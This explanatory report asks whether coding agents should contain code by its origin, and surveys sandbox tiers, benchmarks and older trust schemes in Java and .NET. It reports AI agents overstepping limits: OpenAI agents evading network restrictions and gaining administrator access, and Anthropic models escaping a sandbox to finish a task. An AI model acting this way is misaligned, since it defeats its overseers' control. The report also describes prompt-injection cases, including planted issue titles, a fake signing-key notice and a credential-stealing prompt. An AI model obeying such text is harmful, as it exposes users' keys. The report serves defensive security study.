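# Should the origin of an AI agent's code decide how strictly the code is contained?

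## What are the three origins of code, and why might they matter for containment?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read a software project's files, edit them and run commands, often on a developer's own machine. The code they run comes from three sources. The development team wrote some of it before the agent started, and the model writes some as it works. Occasionally, an attacker shapes some of it by planting text where the agent will read it.

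Engineers usually confine an agent's code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. A sandbox can apply the same limits to all code, or looser limits to code with a trustworthy origin and tighter ones to the rest. Which design works better depends partly on whether the software can tell the origins apart, which is difficult.

### How an agent comes to run code

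Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It runs a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. If it returns a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

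The model never executes anything itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application controls whether a requested call runs. The harness, together with the operating system beneath it, is therefore the natural place to enforce limits.

The loop is vulnerable because the user's request, the project's files, the output of earlier commands and any web pages all reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing reliably stops the model from treating a sentence in a web page as an order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the operator hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an issue report, a document or a log entry. The operator's own request may be innocent. Willison (2026) relays a case in which Cline, a coding-agent project,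 ran Claude Code automatically on every new issue in its public repository, so a suitably worded issue title could make the agent execute commands.

How often this works depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one red-teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Resistance has since improved again, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the documentation for two newer Anthropic models. Lighter models can do far worse. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) planted deliberately strong injections in small Python repair tasks and had qwen3.5-flash do the repairs. With no limits on what it could do, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 47 of 75 runs.

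None of these rates is zero, which is the basic reason for also having a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands write only inside the working directory and sends all internet traffic through a proxy that checks the destination. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the developer's login keys. It could also break out of the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limit. The operating system applies both limits to each command and to every script or program the command starts. But a sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from third-party servers have to supply their own protection.

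### The three origins, in one small task

*Operator-written code* is code that the people who deploy or use the agent wrote, or reviewed and accepted. *Model-written code* is code the language model produces during a task. *Injection-influenced code* is code whose content or execution changed because of instructions an attacker placed in material the agent read. A design that contains code by origin would assign each type to an isolation tier, a fixed set of limits on how long code can run and on its access to the kernel, files, network and credentials.

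Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a library that handles dates. The agent runs the team's usual test command, `pytest`, and sees the failure. It then writes and runs a short script to print intermediate values. The values point to an outdated time-zone package, so the agent reads a web page about the package, then writes and runs a setup script that follows the page's installation steps. Finally, it corrects an expected value in the test file and runs `pytest` again.

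| Step | Who wrote the command or script | Whose code executes | Text the model has read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run `pytest` | The team | The team's, plus its dependencies | The request, some project files |
| 2. Run the helper script | The model | The model's, plus any project code it imports | Also the test output |
| 3. Read the web page | No new script | None from the page | Also the web page |
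| 4. Run the setup script | The model, perhaps steered by the page | The model's, plus whatever it installs | As above |
| 5. Run `pytest` again | The team | The team's, the model's edit and the new package | Also the setup output |

Step 1 is operator-written, step 2 is model-written, and step 4 is injection-influenced if someone poisoned the page. Step 5 is harder to classify. The command is identical to the one in step 1, but `pytest` imports and executes test files and project modules, and the model has just changed one of those files. A rule that gave the team's own commands generous limits would give the same limits to the model's code, and to an attacker's code if the web page had influenced the edit. Bouras and colleagues, whose system checks commands before they run, note that approving `pytest` also approves whatever project code it loads, so they still want a process sandbox underneath.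 An origin label therefore has to cover at least the command and the files it will load.

The other boundaries between origins are also unreliable. Operator-written code usually includes packages that nobody on the team has read. Code can also fetch its real payload later. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* reports a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, in which a setup script in an ordinary-looking repository pulled a command from an internet address record at run time. The malicious code was never in the repository, so nobody could have chosen the right label by inspecting the files.

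Review is supposed to turn model-written code into operator-written code, but it is unclear how reliable a typical review is. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as prompts piled up. A high approval rate would be fine if nearly all the requests were harmless. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also suggests that a mode that automates approvals leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The real-world part of that evidence comes from sessions the company's safety systems had already flagged, so it may not describe ordinary sessions. The evidence also concerns approvals of actions, and a careful reading of a finished change may catch more. Still, a person clicking to approve code is weak grounds for moving it into a more trusted class.

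Injection-influenced code can also be operator-written or model-written, because those two labels describe who wrote the code, while "injection-influenced" describes why it has its content or why it ran. For example, an attacker could plant text on a web page that gets the agent to run the team's own deployment script, written entirely by the operator, at the wrong moment.

Even the harmless-looking helper script in step 2 is open to doubt. Bouras and colleagues treat all repository contents and command output as untrusted, because any contributor may have altered them. In their motivating example, a tampered test file makes the test run print an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should paste in a new one, which the attacker controls. By that standard, the model had read untrusted text before it wrote the helper script or used the web.

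### Exposure, influence and authority

Distinguishing three facts about an action clears up much of the confusion about origin. Exposure is whether untrusted text was in the model's context when it chose the action. Influence is whether that text changed the action. Authority is whether the user permitted the action.

Exposure is the easy one to track, because every tool result passes through the harness on its way into the prompt. The harness can record that the web page arrived at step 3 and that steps 4 and 5 came after it. But when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Bolin explains that this version includes an encrypted item preserving the model's understanding of what came before. The record of exposure has to survive that replacement, or the web page will disappear from the log while its effects remain.

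Nobody can read influence off a log in the same way. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, an ordinary log shows only a successful, authorised call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, treats indirect injection as a problem of tracking influence as well as information flow. Influence is hard to track because the model mixes all its inputs together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that everything in the context affected the output. One could estimate an input's effect by removing or altering it and checking whether the agent's actions change, but the same paper lists this as a research direction.

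Many more agents can be exposed to an injection than are influenced by it. Bouras and colleagues tested their defence in 75 runs, each with a planted injection, and the model proposed the attacker's action in 34. Some of the other agents may never have opened the poisoned file, and text can sway a model without producing the one action the experimenters were watching for. But treating all 75 as hijacked would probably have been wrong quite often, and it would be wrong nearly always for a model as resistant as the recent Claude models.

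Users also often want outside content to influence the agent. Software documentation is full of instructions, and Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, give installation commands as an example of why it is hard for a filter to separate instructions from data in a repository. The setup script in step 4 should follow the web page if the page's instructions are genuine. Under the definition in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), an injection occurs when outside content gains influence over the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent.

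Authority therefore has to come from outside the text, and Bouras and colleagues derive it from the user's request. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call receives only that request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness then freezes that list, so later text cannot extend it. In two of the 75 runs, the prediction left out a write permission that the repair required. The request "fix the failing test" is also vague about what it authorizes. It surely covers editing the library, probably covers updating a package, and surely doesn't cover replacing a signing key.

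The three facts do not always occur together. With an honest web page, the setup script has exposure, influence and authority. A poisoned page that the model ignores produces only exposure, while one that works produces exposure and influence but no authority. An agent can also take an unauthorised action without any attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off, used a shared package service to get around their network restrictions, compromised infrastructure at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outsider was directing them, so a system that looked only for injected text would have found none.

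An instruction can also come from an authorized user without reflecting what that user wants. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Because the user had entered the prompt, the instruction looked as trustworthy by origin as an instruction can.

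### The argument over tiers

The practical argument for tiers is that strict containment makes an agent less useful. The Claude chat service runs code in a temporary container on a server, with no access to the user's files. Anthropic says this keeps the possible damage minimal but also restricts what Claude can do, and that a coding agent without access to the user's files, shell and network has limited usefulness. In the date-library task, a sandbox with no network would stop the setup script from downloading the package. If the harness could identify step 1 as running only the team's unmodified code, it could give that run the access the team already gives it every day and keep the strict limits for step 4.

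Bouras and colleagues tested tighter control in a system that restricts each agent's permissions but does not sort code by origin. The restrictions cut successful attacks from 47 runs in 75 to 3, but completed repairs also fell from 72 to 68, and mean running time rose from 145 to 316 seconds. Much of the slowdown seems to come from the model retrying refused actions. Each repair involved only one bug, and the researchers expect that larger jobs might run into missing permissions more often.

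The risks also differ in kind. The team's code has a history of running without incident. Model-written code mostly goes wrong by accident. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, more than 90% of which had at least one vulnerability, though vulnerabilities matter much more in an application on the public internet than in a helper script that runs for two seconds. Injection-influenced code serves someone who wants the credentials, and limits that contain a badly written script may not contain one designed to get past them. Browsers already restrict newly loaded scripts for similar reasons, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that an authenticated origin, such as a code change from a verified maintainer, might justify more permissive rules if their scope is carefully limited.

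The same work also supplies much of the case against letting origin decide how strictly code is contained. Authentication establishes where something came from, but not whether it is safe. The work calls for a system that blocks prohibited actions whatever their cause, and it treats the model as untrusted throughout, whether the problem is an attacker, an error or a misaligned goal. Costa and colleagues label data by its source, but they warn that models working only from trusted data can still misread the user and do comparable damage. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox just to finish a task. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whichever of the three origins the code has, so nobody needs to identify the origin.

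If labels are too generous, an attacker can reach the looser tier by getting code into a file that a trusted command will load, as in step 5. If they are too cautious, everything after the agent reads its first web page counts as suspect, and nearly all the work ends up in the strict tier anyway. A uniform sandbox has benefits as well as drawbacks. When Anthropic put Claude Code inside one, permission prompts fell by 84%, because a firm boundary made it reasonable to let the agent work uninterrupted.

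A team that adopts tiers still has to build the strict sandbox, since it needs somewhere to run code of doubtful origin. The looser setting lets the agent do more work, but it risks harm whenever code that should be in the strict sandbox runs there instead. For the second `pytest` run, whether the benefit justifies the risk depends on whether the harness can establish that the model edited the test file, and on what that file could access in the looser setting.

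## What isolation tiers can an agent's code run in, and what do they cost?

A program opens files, starts other programs and sends data over a network by making system calls to the operating system's kernel. Isolation technologies differ mainly in how they handle those calls. The least isolated code makes them directly to the kernel of the developer's machine (the host), while the most isolated code runs on its own kernel and never reaches the host's kernel directly. A separate kernel is harder to escape from, but it usually takes longer to start and uses more memory.

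### Five tiers, from direct execution to microVMs

With direct execution, the harness starts each command as an ordinary process under the developer's account. The operating system restricts the code only as much as it restricts the developer, so the code can read the developer's login keys without exploiting any flaw. Direct execution adds no delay, and many people seem to use it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, and fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, so the figure is only a rough indication.

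In the next tier, code still runs on the host's kernel, but the kernel blocks some of its requests. On Linux, Landlock restricts a process to listed file paths and network ports, and seccomp blocks whole types of system call. Bubblewrap, also for Linux, gives a process its own view of the filesystem, the network and other running programs. Seatbelt enforces a similar policy on macOS. The restricted program can still call the kernel that enforces the restrictions, as gVisor's documentation explains for the Linux tools, so a bug in any permitted call could give an attacker control of the host. Some programs also depend on very broad system calls, which makes a tight filter hard to write.

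These restrictions add very little overhead. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a sandbox from Landlock and seccomp and tested it on a Linux workstation. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command. Redis, a database, handled about 75,200 write requests a second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside, a difference within the noise. Finer checks added more delay. When a supervising process had to approve each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, though that hardly matters beside the time a call to a language model takes. Wang and Zheng were testing their own tool, and its threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

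Containers, such as Docker's, package a program with its own files and libraries and hide the host's files and processes from it. They still share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects every container on the host, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. The software that sets up containers can also fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in runc, which many container systems use to start containers. The flaw left open a reference to a directory on the host, and a specially built container could use it to reach the host's files.

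In Wang and Zheng's tests, a command in a new Docker container took roughly a quarter of a second, about 44 times as long as one in Sandlock. Redis ran in Docker at about 76% of its normal speed. The delay for each new container is trivial for a service that runs for weeks but more noticeable for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, although a harness can avoid most of it by keeping one container open for the whole session.

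gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. If a sandboxed script asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the call. For work that does need the host, the Sentry makes a small set of calls of its own, and a helper process supplies the files. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which have no code in common. gVisor's *Security Model* adds that the system offers little defence against hardware side channels, where code infers secrets from effects such as the timing of the processor.

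How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for programs that mainly calculate, because their instructions run directly on the processor. System calls are slower. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting one at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of AI agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. Those agents spent most of their time waiting 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so the overhead made little difference. The slowdown would probably be noticeable for a coding agent that compiles a large project, because it reads many more files. Some software will also fail because the Sentry does not implement every kernel feature.

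A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the processor separates its memory from the host's. A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the usual simulated devices. An attacker who takes over a microVM's kernel still controls only that microVM. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the virtual machine monitor (the host software that supplies the virtual disk and network card) or in the parts of the host's kernel that support it. The *Security Model* warns that this supporting code can be complex, and that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system more secure than gVisor.

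Amazon built the best-known microVM system, Firecracker, for Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), containers did not isolate customers strongly enough, and traditional virtual machines could not scale as fast as customers wanted. Amazon Web Services (2019) reported that each microVM launched in under 125 milliseconds and had a memory footprint below 5 MB. A programmer's blog post, *Firecracker* (2021), quotes the specification, which measures launch time from the request to start the machine to the start of its first program. The cloud machines the programmer had previously used took about a minute to start.

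An agent's script can't run until its libraries and data have loaded, so boot times of around a tenth of a second understate the wait for a data-analysis script in any tier. *Readie* (2026) identifies this loading as a cause of long start-up times in existing agent sandboxes. Its system starts from saved memory snapshots in which common libraries are already loaded.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond a single microVM by running the agent in one virtual machine and the software that enforces its limits in another. Hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host. Even if the agent takes over its own machine's kernel, it still has to send every file and network request through the second machine. On a development board, the prototype slowed file access by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by at least half.

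### Boundary strength and authority

A strong boundary makes it hard for code to reach anything the operator did not give it. The operator decides separately what to give the code, and most of the entries below depend on that decision, so they show typical arrangements.

| Tier | Kernel | Files | Network | Credentials | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | The host's | Everything the user can open | Open | Any the user's account can read | Changes stay on the host |
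| Operating-system restrictions | The host's, with some calls blocked | Listed folders | Off, or listed destinations | Any in readable folders or inherited settings | The process ends, but file changes stay |
| Container | The host's | Its own, plus shared folders | Separate, usually with outward access | Those the operator passes in | Until deletion, except for shared folders |
| gVisor | The Sentry, which makes limited host calls | As for a container | The Sentry's own network software | As for a container | As for a container |
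| MicroVM | Its own | A virtual disk, plus shared folders | A virtual network card, often behind a proxy | Those the operator passes in, or none if a host proxy adds them to requests | Until deletion, except for shared folders |

If a microVM contains the password to a company's production database, code inside it can log in and delete the data without attacking the microVM. A helper script under Landlock that can read one folder, with no network access and no credentials, can do little harm unless it exploits a kernel bug. Many teams would rather have an attacker in control of the script than of the microVM, even though the script has the weaker boundary.

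Docker's *Isolation layers* documents a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM, where code can use some of the developer's keys without being able to read them. A proxy on the host adds the keys for AI services to outgoing requests, so the microVM never stores them. By default, the product also forwards the developer's SSH agent, a helper program (unrelated to AI agents) that uses the developer's private keys to log in to other machines. Those keys stay on the host too, but any process in the microVM can use the helper to authenticate. A malicious setup script could therefore log in as the developer to any server that accepts those keys and that the network rules allow.

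The same documentation describes several ways to share files. In the usual mode, the agent can read and change the developer's project folder directly, including files that the developer's own tools will later run outside the microVM. A stricter mode gives the agent a private copy and makes the original read-only, but the agent can still read everything in the original, including password files that the developer has set Git to ignore.

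Keeping a credential out of the sandbox prevents code from copying it, but code can still misuse it through the proxy. Even Airlock, which has a much stronger boundary, doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of remote services that the user has authorized. A team can limit this misuse by granting less access, such as by issuing a key that can only read one repository, or by writing network rules that allow downloads from a package service but not uploads. Wang and Zheng's sandbox supports these network rules and can run the stages of one task under different limits. A proxy has to decrypt encrypted web traffic to apply the rules to it, so the sandboxed program must accept a certificate that allows this.

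A sandbox's lifetime also affects how much authority its code has, because each command can use whatever earlier ones left behind. Docker's microVMs keep their files across restarts until the user deletes them. Using a new sandbox for every command would prevent this carryover, but would repeat the start-up overhead and lose useful work. As a compromise, Sandlock holds file changes aside until the harness accepts or discards them. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves only the differences between successive states and can restore an earlier state in a few milliseconds.

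A team could therefore run code from all three origins behind the same boundary and still vary network access, credentials and shared folders by origin. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each restriction hinders the agent's work.

### What coding agents use

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the July 2026 source code of eleven agents, mostly coding agents, for *Harness Engineering* and found that five had no built-in sandbox.

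| Agent | Isolation for the commands it runs |
|---|---|
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted processes on Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Docker, Bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, restricted processes on Windows |
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt, if the user turns it on |
| OpenHands | Docker, Apptainer containers or a remote workspace |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity containers or Bubblewrap, depending on configuration |
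| Hermes | None on the user's machine by default, with containers and remote machines as options |
| Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi | None built in |

Codex has the most extensive sandbox. It keeps a project's Git records read-only even when the agent may write to the rest of the folder. Gemini CLI also removes likely credentials from a command's environment before running it. Sandboxing like this takes thousands of lines of code, and not every large project has built it. Hermes and OpenCode, each with more than half a million lines, instead check the text of commands against permission rules or lists of dangerous patterns. Pi's developers chose not to include a sandbox, reasoning that users could mistake a partial one for a real security boundary.

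Checking the text of commands is a poor substitute for a sandbox, because the same command can be written in many ways. Rashidi summarizes a study that collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and used a language model to look for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. The study did not test Hermes or OpenCode, whose more elaborate checks may do better.

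None of the sandboxes in the study's comparison changes its limits based on who wrote the code. Gemini CLI adjusts its limits to the user's chosen approval mode. Pi and Gemini CLI also let the user mark a project's folder as trusted, but they use this to determine which of the project's settings and instructions to load, not how to isolate commands.

The built-in tools seem to have stayed at about this level. In October 2026, Prasakis still listed the sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and xAI's Grok Build as not using a separate kernel. A developer who wants a separate kernel can run the whole agent inside a product such as Docker's. Even then, some tools may run outside the boundary. Docker warns that local tool servers registered through its gateway run on the host, and Bolin similarly noted that the Codex sandbox does not cover outside tool servers.

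### How much restrictions slow an agent down

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affected twelve models, each running in a coding harness such as Claude Code or Codex. Each model attempted the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark three times at each of three restriction levels. The open level gave the agent full administrator (root) rights, and the middle level removed only those rights. The strict level, based on controls from a US government security standard, also made most of the filesystem read-only and limited the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use, plus the model provider's own. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so the limits appeared to them as ordinary errors.

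At the strict level, every model's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). The average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%, with the largest rise for Grok 4.5. With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little, but the overall drop in success and rise in cost are clear.

Part of the loss was inevitable. Seven tasks required something that the strict level forbids, so no agent could have completed them. The researchers showed that the other 82 were still solvable, and across all twelve models the results on those were:

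| Result (% of runs) | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The agents rarely gave up when the system refused an action, but the other routes they tried were often expensive. In one pair of tasks that the researchers ran 100 times per level with GPT-5.6 Luna, the median cost roughly tripled at the strict level, almost always because the agent was building tools from source or finding substitute data. The success rate on one task stayed at 84%, so a team checking only success rates would have missed the added cost. On the other task, it fell from 90% to 29%.

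Blocked network requests were the most common obstacle, and agents kept retrying them. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a privilege. Bouras and colleagues also attributed much of their system's slowdown to retries. Agents that knew the rules in advance might waste less effort, but the study did not test this.

The strict rules lowered success mainly on a minority of tasks. On 50 of the 82 solvable tasks, the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the rules, and the agent's success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before deploying an agent, a team could use the same method by running its usual build and test commands under the proposed limits, then allowing the domains or folders that the failing commands need.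 The researchers deliberately made no such additions for particular tasks, so a well-adjusted policy would probably lower success less than theirs did. They measured only how the limits affected performance, not whether the limits would stop an attack.

These losses matter far more than differences in start-up time. An extra tenth of a second for a microVM is negligible in a task that takes minutes, whereas a blocked download can cause the agent to fail. Removing administrator rights alone accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in success on the solvable tasks. Docker's microVMs let the agent keep those rights because they rely on the virtual machine, rather than limits on the agent inside it, to protect the host. A stronger boundary may therefore let a team relax some of the restrictions that most reduce agents' success, whatever the code's origin, but it cannot make a powerful credential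 or an open network connection safe.

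## What happened when earlier systems set privileges by where code came from?

Coding agents don't yet restrict code according to who wrote it, but programming languages, operating systems and web services have done something similar for decades. Some of those schemes are still in use. Developers who abandoned theirs published their reasons for doing so, which have less to do with origin than one might expect.

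### Biba's integrity model

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba developed a model of integrity (protection against improper changes) for a secure military computer. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, assigns a level to every running process and every file. A file's level reflects how much damage sabotaging it could do, while a process's level is based on how far the organisation trusts its user.

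Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a process loses trust when it reads less trusted data. If L(p) is the level of a process p and L(f) is the level of a file f, there are three rules:

- When p reads f, the level of p becomes min(L(p), L(f)).
- p may change f only if L(f) ≤ L(p).
- p may call on another process q only if L(q) ≤ L(p).

Running a program counts as reading it, because the process takes its instructions from the file.

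Suppose the files of the date library have level 2 and the web page with the installation steps has level 1. The agent's process starts at level 2 and can edit the library. After it reads the page, its level drops to min(2, 1) = 1, so it can write a setup script at level 1 but can no longer edit the library. Any other level-2 process that ran the script would also drop to level 1.

Data can therefore never pass from a lower level to a higher one, however long the chain of reads and writes. A process that has read a file is at or below that file's level, and it can change only files at or below its own level.

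The policy is awkward to live with, as MITRE conceded. A process can lock itself out of files it needs simply by reading something, and the only remedy is to restart it. The same work considers several alternatives, which differ in what happens when a process reads less trusted data:

| Policy | Effect of the read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | The process drops to the data's level | It may lose the right to change files it needs |
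| Low-water mark for files too | The process drops, and so does any file it later changes | Low levels can spread to everything, and improper changes still happen |
| Audit only | The system records the lower level but blocks nothing | The record shows possible corruption without preventing it |
| Strict integrity | The system refuses the read | Much of the data becomes unreadable |
| Ring | None | The program has to check the data itself |

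A coding agent that has to read web pages and then edit trusted files faces much the same choice. None of the policies helps if the levels are wrong, and Biba left assigning them to people outside the system. Later commercial systems assigned levels automatically, using facts a computer could check, such as where a program was stored or who had signed it.

### Java's Security Manager

Early web pages could include small Java programs called applets, which the visitor's browser downloaded and ran. According to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a proposal to retire Java's protection mechanism, the first version of Java distinguished only between code from a remote machine and code already on the local one. Local code could do anything, while applets ran in a sandbox without access to resources such as files. Java's libraries enforced this by checking with a component called the Security Manager before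 each sensitive operation, which was manageable when Java had only eight core packages.

Java's developers then let applets carry digital signatures, so that a signed applet could have the same access as local code. In Java 1.2, they stopped trusting local code automatically, because it could now reach databases and other valuable resources. All code started out untrusted, and users granted specific permissions to specific pieces of code. Before a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to it.

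This was much more precise, but hardly anyone used it. A developer who only wanted to limit which files a program could read still had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. If a library needed a permission, the developer usually had to grant it to the application calling the library too, even if the application had no use for it. Mullan says it was often easiest to grant everything. The checks were also slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

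The Security Manager also took a lot of work to maintain. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own. For example, an application without permission to read files could get the local time only because the time library used its own permission to open Java's time-zone file. Few applications turned the Security Manager on, and most of those gave all their code every permission.

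In 2018, Oracle removed the browser plug-in that ran applets, starting with its Java 11 release. Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021, and Java 24 permanently disabled it through a change that Mullan (2024) recorded in *Integrated* on 12 November 2024. Only a non-functional programming interface remains, and a later release will remove it, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*.

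The stated reasons were low use, complexity, slow checks, the maintenance burden and a poor match with current threats. By Mullan's count, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. The threat it had handled best, malicious code in applets, had receded because Java no longer supported applets. The developers do not argue that remote code deserves as much trust as local code. They were arguing for dropping work they no longer wanted to do, but the evidence of low use is fairly convincing because Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings that Java had shown since version 17.

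### Code access security in .NET

Microsoft's .NET Framework, a platform for running programs on Windows, had a similar mechanism called code access security (CAS). According to Microsoft's *Code access security and ADO.NET*, CAS used the code's web address, site and zone, and any digital signature, as evidence of its origin. An administrator's policy set permissions based on this evidence, and .NET checked them along the chain of calls, much as Java did.

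The zone caused the most visible trouble. By default, a program on the computer's own disk had full trust, but the same program on a company's shared network drive had restricted permissions and often crashed. Microsoft's *My application works from my local machine, but throws a SecurityException* (2003) recommends signing the program and setting each computer to trust the signature. One reader replied that people usually just copied the program to the C: drive. The Wonk (2003), who answered programmers' questions online, explained that this worked because anything on the hard disk counted as local. The copied program was no safer, but it now had every permission, including one that let it turn off CAS for its whole process with a single line of code.

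The rule also left out most of the danger, because native Windows programs, which don't run on .NET, started from the same network drive with all of the user's rights. Microsoft's *Poll* reasoned that blocking only the .NET programs served no useful security purpose, and a service pack lifted the restriction in August 2008. Microsoft's *FullTrust on the LocalIntranet* explains that the policy stayed the same, but .NET started to record a program launched from a network drive as coming from the local computer. The new label also covered libraries in the same folder as the program, but not those in subfolders.

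The next major version, .NET Framework 4, turned off the machine-wide policy by default. Dai (2009), in *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model*, called the policy powerful but extremely difficult to get right. The policy's settings did not carry over between versions. It also could not restrict native programs, so Dai thought the operating system was a better place for such rules. Dai also questioned whether anyone could be sure that every combination of calls was safe when code at several trust levels ran together. The replacement sandbox had two levels, full trust and one restricted set of permissions.

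At that stage, a program that ran other people's code could choose that code's permissions and could still base them on origin. Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* points to a function that takes evidence of origin and returns a standard set of permissions. But the same page now warns against using CAS to enforce security boundaries based on origin, and says that Microsoft will not patch escapes from the CAS sandbox. Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003* says that most CAS programming interfaces were retired in .NET 5, which came out in 2020.

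Microsoft explains elsewhere that it gave that warning because code inside .NET had too many ways to gain privileges it should not have had. This is a problem with enforcing privileges, not necessarily with setting them by origin. The company recommends boundaries that the operating system provides, such as containers, virtualization and separate user accounts.

### The Mark of the Web and Office macros

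Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive from the internet. The label includes a zone number, such as 3 for the internet or 2 for a trusted site. The label affects whether Office runs macros, which are small programs inside documents and a common way to deliver malware.

Users who opened a marked document used to see a warning with a button that enabled its macros. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a stricter default without that button, so users have to remove the mark in the file's properties. Microsoft began introducing it in a preview release in April 2022. It then paused the change and resumed it on 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022). Business customers on the slowest update schedule received the new default in January 2023.

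Office runs the macros despite the mark if the file is in a folder designated as trusted, a trusted publisher signed them, an administrator's policy allows them, or the user clicked the old button to allow them before the change. Companies that rely on macros need exceptions like these, but anyone who can save a file to a trusted folder can get its macros to run.

The mark is easy to lose. It exists only on disks that use NTFS, the usual Windows format, so many memory sticks can't hold it. Microsoft's OneDrive program does not add it to the files it synchronizes. Software that unpacks archives has to copy the mark to each file it creates, and *Trust Propagation Failure in the Recursive-Execution Path of Nested Archives* (Byeon, 2026) found that 7-Zip and Alzip sometimes fail to do this, even though their developers had already released fixes. Byeon put a harmless program in a zip file, then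 put that file in a second zip file that carried the mark. The program kept the mark when Byeon used the extract command, but when Byeon double-clicked it inside the archive viewer, the tool wrote an identical temporary copy without the mark. The developers had probably fixed the extraction routine and overlooked the one that opens files from the viewer. Byeon tested only one program and one archive layout, so the test doesn't show how common such failures are.

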